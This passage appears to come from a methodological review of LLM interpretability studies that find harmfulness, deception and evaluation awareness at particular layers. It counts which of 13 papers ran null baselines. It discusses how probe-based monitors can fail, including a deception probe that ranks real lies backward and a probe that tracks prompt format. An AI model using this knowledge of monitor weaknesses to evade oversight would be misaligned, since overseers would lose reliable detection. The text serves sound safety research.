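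*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) explains that this gap gives only an initial range, and a second step locates the layers more precisely. Aligned models sometimes refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as those in XSTest. Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights of a block of layers by a factor above 1 and extended the block one layer at a time. The model refused more of these prompts if the added layer mattered for safety; otherwise, the added layer diluted the effect. Baek's slides, also titled *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, list the final ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so its "middle" block lies within the first 40% of the network.

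The cosine gap is weak evidence of where a model starts to recognize harm. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a part shared by all prompts, such as the effect of the chat template, and a perpendicular part specific to the prompt. Let f be the prompt-specific share of the squared length, and c the cosine between the prompt-specific parts of two prompts. The cosine between the full activations is then

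cos = (1 − f) + f · c.

The table assumes that c is 0.3 for two normal prompts and 0.1 for a normal and a malicious one, at every layer.

| Prompt-specific share f | Cosine, normal pair | Cosine, mixed pair | Difference in angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.9° |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 2.9° |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 7.2° |

The angular gap grows about eightfold, but a linear probe could do equally well in all three rows. The probe's offset cancels the shared part, and scaling up the prompt-specific parts increases the gap between the classes and the spread within them by the same factor. At the last token, the shared part should be largest in the early layers, because every prompt ends with the same template. An angular gap that appears in the middle layers may therefore mean only that the prompt-specific part has become large enough to affect the angle.

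*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the cosine analysis and took the widening gap as direct evidence that the model's mechanism for detecting malicious prompts had switched on. It concluded that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content, but Zhou and colleagues' probes passed 95% accuracy within a few layers of the embedding. The replication also drew its normal prompts from one dataset and its malicious ones from jailbreak attacks, so every mixed pair combined two sources while every normal pair came from one. It lacked a null baseline of mixed pairs from two harmless sources, such as cooking questions and programming questions. If those pairs show a similar gap at the same layers, the layers are not specific to safety.

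Li, Yao and colleagues ran a base-checkpoint null on three of their four models (Phi-3 has no public base version) and concluded that safety layers result from alignment. This seems to conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues and of Weng and colleagues, whose probes detected harmfulness about as well in base models as in aligned ones. Both findings could be right, because alignment may enlarge the difference between the representations of harmful and harmless prompts, relative to what they share, without making harmfulness easier for a probe to detect.

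The scaling experiment is better evidence because it tests the effect of changing the model. Li, Yao and colleagues also found that freezing the safety layers during fine-tuning led to far fewer harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning, with similar task performance. This result would support the claimed location only if freezing an equally long block of layers elsewhere protected the model less. Baek also points out that the study covered few models, used a private dataset of only 721 items and did not test strong jailbreaks.

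### Deception in three stages

In *Caught in the Act*, an anonymous 2025 conference submission, six models from the Qwen2.5 family, two of them distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, wrote truthful or deceptive arguments about exam questions. Linear probes on the final token classified the arguments. The paper reports that probe accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, and then declined slightly. Peak accuracy was below 70% for models with fewer than three billion parameters, about 80% for larger ones, and above 90% for the larger of the two distilled models.

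The paper includes two checks on whether the probes detected deception or a correlate. The first was to repeatedly train a probe and remove its direction from the activations until accuracy fell to chance. That took about 20 rounds in the 3B model and nearly 100 in the 14B model. The second was to use gradients to see which parts of the input influenced the probe. Neither check removes the correlation between deception and its cues. A writing style or a topic can also occupy dozens of directions, so the number of rounds shows how redundantly the activations encode the label, whether the probe is detecting deception or a correlate.

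The paper also compared the probes with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which read the arguments and judged whether they were deceptive. Neither model had labeled examples to learn this dataset's cues from, so they are not a substitute for a trained text classifier. A word-count classifier trained on the same arguments could still overturn the claim that the probes detect deception. The trend with model size needs a similar check, because only 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. The researchers filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but any that remained would have made the small models' labels noisier.

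The shape of the curve has no null baseline. An untrained network might also start near chance at the final token, because information from the rest of the argument reaches that position only through attention. The slight decline may be noise. With 500 test arguments, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so confirming a drop of two or three points would require a paired comparison of the two layers on the same arguments.

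### One direction at one layer

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) look for the layer where safe and unsafe texts are most separable and train a linear classifier there. They apply the method to several domains, tasks that include detecting toxicity and prompt injection, and 16 languages other than English. They conclude that the separation "emerges from a single layer direction in the activation space".

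That range of domains, tasks and languages is a strength, since a cue that works in one dataset may fail in another. But a linear classifier for two classes always produces a single direction, so finding one does not show that there is only one. The simplest test is to delete the direction and train a new classifier. *Caught in the Act* did this for deception and found dozens of directions that predicted the label. Comparing the chosen direction with covariance-matched random directions would show whether it is unusual or whether many directions separate the classes.

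The claim that a concept emerges "at one layer" is also partly a product of the method, because some layer always has the highest score. If the next five layers score almost as well, the scores form a plateau. The researcher can resample the texts, find the best layer each time and report how much it varies. The paper's abstract mentions no null baselines, but abstracts often leave out controls, so the count below excludes the paper.

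### Readable at layer 16, refused later

Some language models save computation by skipping layers for certain tokens. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) found that this can make the models less safe. To find out whether the skipped layers recognize harmful requests or turn that recognition into a refusal, they trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the last token of the prompt. The probe's AUROC reached 0.946 at layer 16.

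Li and Harris found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts fell on the harmful side of the probe's cutoff at layer 20 but still received a harmful answer, and they conclude that a model can represent harmfulness without refusing. They report no null for the probe, and good results from a text-only classifier could weaken the claim that the model had recognized harmful intent. Lee and Kondor's word counts had an AUROC of 0.981 on a different set of jailbreak prompts. The count of 62 is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, a probe with an AUROC of 0.946 and a cutoff midway between the means would also put 13% of harmless prompts on the harmful side.

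The interventions support the distinction between recognition and refusal more directly. Skipping one later layer turned only 6 of 176 refusals (3.4%) into harmful answers. In one further case, restoring a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. These reversals show that later layers can decide the outcome. A disturbance of the same size in a random direction would show whether these layers play a specific role or whether a few refusals are fragile. Li and Harris ran a random control in another experiment, where they copied the layer-16 activation from a harmful prompt into a harmless one. The model began its answer with a partial refusal, which a random vector of the same length did not produce. They report this result for a single pair of prompts.

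### A depth band chosen in advance

*DangerLens* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models that behaved alike but were trained differently. In each pair, one model went straight to safety training, while the other first trained on 1,000 examples of harmful compliance and then received the same safety training. The comparison covered three sizes of Qwen1.5, with three training runs per size. After safety training, both kinds of model complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a benchmark.

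*DangerLens* uses a "Jacobian lens" rather than a classifier trained on labels. The lens estimates an activation's effect on the final layer and converts the result into a ranking of words. Another language model then counts how many of the top 20 words name a harmful goal or a means of achieving it that is relevant to the prompt. The count was generally higher with prior harmful exposure. The average difference was largest in the 4B model, at 0.106 words, and the difference in that model peaked at 0.255 near the middle of the network. The peak came later in the 0.5B and 7B models. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difference is strongest in intermediate and later layers.

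The main result averages all layers between 45% and 90% of the network's depth. The researchers chose this band after inspecting a pilot run but before seeing the remaining results, so they could not adjust it to fit those later results. Choosing the band in advance is a simple way to avoid searching many layers for the best score, though a strict test would leave out the pilot run.

Randomly flipping the sign of each run's result gives a test similar to shuffling labels, which does not apply here in the usual way. If training history made no difference, each result would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With three runs per model size, there are eight possible combinations of signs, so the one-sided p-value for a single size cannot fall below 1/8. Pooling all nine runs lowers that minimum to 1/512.

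The choice of lens matters more in the smallest model. In one 0.5B run, the difference was 0.111 with the Jacobian lens but −0.006 with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the final output matrix without the Jacobian correction. In the 4B and 7B runs, the difference was smaller with the logit lens but still positive. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that the Jacobian lens is more sensitive. When they applied one lens, fitted to the original model, to both models in each pair, the difference was larger at every size, so it is unlikely to come from fitting a separate lens to each model.

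Two more null baselines could change the interpretation. One model in each pair was trained on 1,000 more examples than the other, so the comparison needs a third branch trained on 1,000 harmless examples before the safety training. If that branch shows the same difference, the cause is the extra training rather than the harmful content. The depth profile also needs a comparison with harmless words, because a lens that reads all words poorly in early layers would show a small difference there even if the models differed as much as in later layers.

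### A count of 13 papers

The table covers papers from 2024 to 2026 that report a layer curve for harmfulness, refusal, deception, truth, sycophancy or evaluation awareness and draw a conclusion about depth, even if they only name the layers where the concept is readable. It also includes two papers that fit these criteria loosely, *DangerLens*, for its word counts, and Jalal-Kamali's study of whether a model asks for clarification or complies. The replication of the safety-layers analysis does not count as a separate paper. The 13 papers are a convenience sample, not a complete list, and no second coder has checked the entries.

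A null counts only if the researchers applied it to the probe or other readout, not just to steering or ablation. Readability "held" if the readout beat every null that tests it, and "failed" if a null could explain the result. A comparison with a base checkpoint doesn't test readability, because it tests where a concept came from. "None found" does not prove that nobody ran a null.

| Paper | Concept and models | Claim about depth | Nulls and results | Readability | Sudden rise |
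|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Harmfulness; base and chat models | Readable within a few layers | Base checkpoint: about as high | Untested | Reported; partly due to identical last tokens |
| Jin and colleagues | Truth and other concepts; 9 models | Sudden understanding at intermediate layers | None found | Untested | Reported, untested |
| Li, Yao and colleagues | Harmfulness; 4 models | Gap opens in middle layers | Base checkpoint, 3 models: different | Untested | Reported, untested |
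| *Caught in the Act* | Deception; 6 models | Chance, peak, slight decline | None found | Untested | Reported, untested |
| Li and Harris | Harmfulness; 1 model | Readable by layer 16 | None found | Untested | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | Hazardous words; 3 sizes | Difference strongest in intermediate and later layers | Matched training history: different, except with the logit lens at 0.5B | Mixed | None reported |
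| Mohammad and Bayazıt | Harmfulness; 4 models | Near zero for eight layers, then a steady climb | Classifier on embeddings: 4 to 7 points lower | Held | None reported |
| Weng and colleagues | Harmfulness and refusal; 18 pairs | Refusal writing shifts to late layers | Shuffled labels: near chance. Base checkpoint: harmfulness about as readable | Held | None reported |
| Hong and Quan | Visual sycophancy; 9 models | Missing image registered at every layer | Shuffled labels: near chance | Held | None reported |
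| Heidari and colleagues | Evaluation awareness; 6 models | Separable at the best layer of every model | Random directions: near 0.5 | Held | None reported |
| Devbunova | Evaluation awareness; 1 model | Usual probe behaves alike at every depth tested | Crossed dataset: probe followed format | Failed | None reported |
| Jayabahu | Truth; several models | Truth readable through the last layer | Crossed dataset: 1.000 after training on both groups | Held | Reported, untested |
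| Jalal-Kamali | Clarify or comply; 1 large model | Climbs to a plateau from layer 36 | Shuffled labels: beaten from layer 16. Smaller model: 60% of the gain | Held | None reported |

Readability held up in six papers, failed in one, was mixed in one and went untested in five. Most of the untested five would probably pass a shuffle control, since an accuracy of 80% or 95% on a reasonable number of held-out prompts is far outside the range of chance. Five papers report a sudden rise, but none tested it against a smooth curve, so the survival rate for sudden rises is unknown.

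| Null | Papers that ran it, out of 13 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 3 | Beaten in all three |
| Control task | 0 | |
| Random directions | 1 | Beaten |
| Untrained network | 0 | |
| Base checkpoint | 3 | Similar in two, different in one |
| Another trained model | 2 | Partly matched in one, different in the other with most readouts |
| Text-only baseline or crossed dataset | 3 | Beaten in two; explained the usual probe in one |
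| Test for a sudden rise | 0 | |

Only three papers ran a shuffle, and all three passed. The same number used a base checkpoint, although shuffling is so easy that one would expect it to be much more common. Three other papers ran none of the nulls in the table, and no paper used an untrained network or tested the rise.

None of the 13 papers used an untrained network, but the sample is small. Even if it were random, this result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 21% of such papers using one (1 − 0.05^(1/13)). In related work, Marks used an untrained network for probes of true and false statements, but did not make the kind of depth claim that the rule requires.

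"Held" also means different things in different rows. Beating random directions, as Heidari and colleagues' probe did, is much easier than passing a test in which format and context point to different labels. In both papers with a crossed dataset, the probe trained on ordinary data failed. The output of Devbunova's probe tracked the format, and that of Jayabahu's tracked the prescribed answer. New probes trained on the crossed data did far better. If those two papers are typical, a demanding null is more likely to change how a probe's score should be interpreted than to show that the activations contain no information about the concept.

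### Selective reporting

Published results probably overstate how often claims pass the controls. Suppose 100 research groups compare their layer curves with untrained networks, and 60 curves pass. All 60 of those groups report the comparison. Of the 40 groups whose curves fail, 10 report the comparison and 30 publish the curve without it, so their papers look as if nobody had tested the curve. A reader who counts only the reported comparisons will find a pass rate of 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%.

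The table cannot show how often this happens, but its one outright failure comes from a paper that set out to test whether other researchers' probes were detecting format. Researchers who find a similar failure in their own probe have less reason to publish it. They may also, rightly, narrow the claim, as Hong and Quan did in their revised paper, and the final version then counts as a success. A count of published claims therefore misses some that controls have already eliminated.

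The wording of the prompts used to build a probe can also bias the result before any null is applied. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. For each pair, Noël built an evaluation-awareness direction in four Qwen2.5 models and correlated the best-layer score with the logarithm of model size. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.988 to 0.939. The two published studies had found trends with opposite signs, and both values fell within this range. Large correlations are easy to get by chance with only four models, but each pair gave much the same slope on separate halves of the test items, so the differences between pairs came mainly from the wording.

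A researcher acting in good faith could get either answer, depending on which reasonable pair of prompts they wrote. Noël also tried 12 ways of filling in details that the published methods leave open, such as which layers to search for the maximum and which tokens to average. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, about ten times the share due to the model itself. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this problem, because each version could score higher than its own shuffled-label baseline.

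Fixing choices in advance helps, as Yang and colleagues did with their depth band, and it helps more if researchers also commit to reporting the null whatever the result. Releasing activations or per-layer scores lets others run controls missing from the original paper. Noël notes that this exposes the most open research groups to the most criticism, and argues that their openness should count in their favor.

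### When a monitor only has to work

Some researchers may object that most of these controls are irrelevant to them. If a probe detects harmful requests, a company can use it as a monitor even if the concept was readable in the base model, an untrained network does nearly as well, or the layer curve has no sudden rise. Joshi and colleagues address a more general objection, that a method that works in practice doesn't need guarantees about what it has identified. They acknowledge real successes, including steering vectors that make models refuse, but reply that causal analysis can help specify when success on a measurable proxy should carry over to new conditions.

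The objection is right about some of the nulls. Comparison with an untrained network tests where the information came from, which a monitor's user may not care about. Li and Harris's practical results also don't depend on their probe, and would stand even if the layer curve were wrong, because their system learned which layers to run from whether complete answers were safe. On one set of jailbreak prompts, 30.21% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 41.67% for an earlier layer-skipping model and only 8.33% for the full model.

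A monitor needs different tests. A text-only baseline still matters, because a word-count classifier that does equally well takes less compute and needs no access to the model's activations. The monitor also has to work on prompts from new sources, at a cutoff fixed in advance. AUROC can overstate how well it works. Under the same assumptions as before, a probe with an AUROC of 0.946 that catches 90% of harmful requests also flags 16% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the probe catches 90 harmful requests in every 100,000 and raises about 16,000 false alarms.

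Claims about depth matter when engineers act on them, for example by freezing certain layers because they are "safety layers", or by monitoring only the layer where deception supposedly peaks. The engineers can test the first choice by freezing an equally long block of layers elsewhere and comparing the results, and the second by choosing the monitoring layer on one dataset and comparing it with other layers on another.

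The defense is weakest for deception, where developers have few confirmed examples from the models they most want to monitor. They cannot check directly that the probe works, so they have to infer it from examples in which researchers told a model to lie or play a role. That inference depends on what the probe detects. Jayabahu's ally-trained probe was perfect on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on, but it ranked almost every case backward when the model lied.
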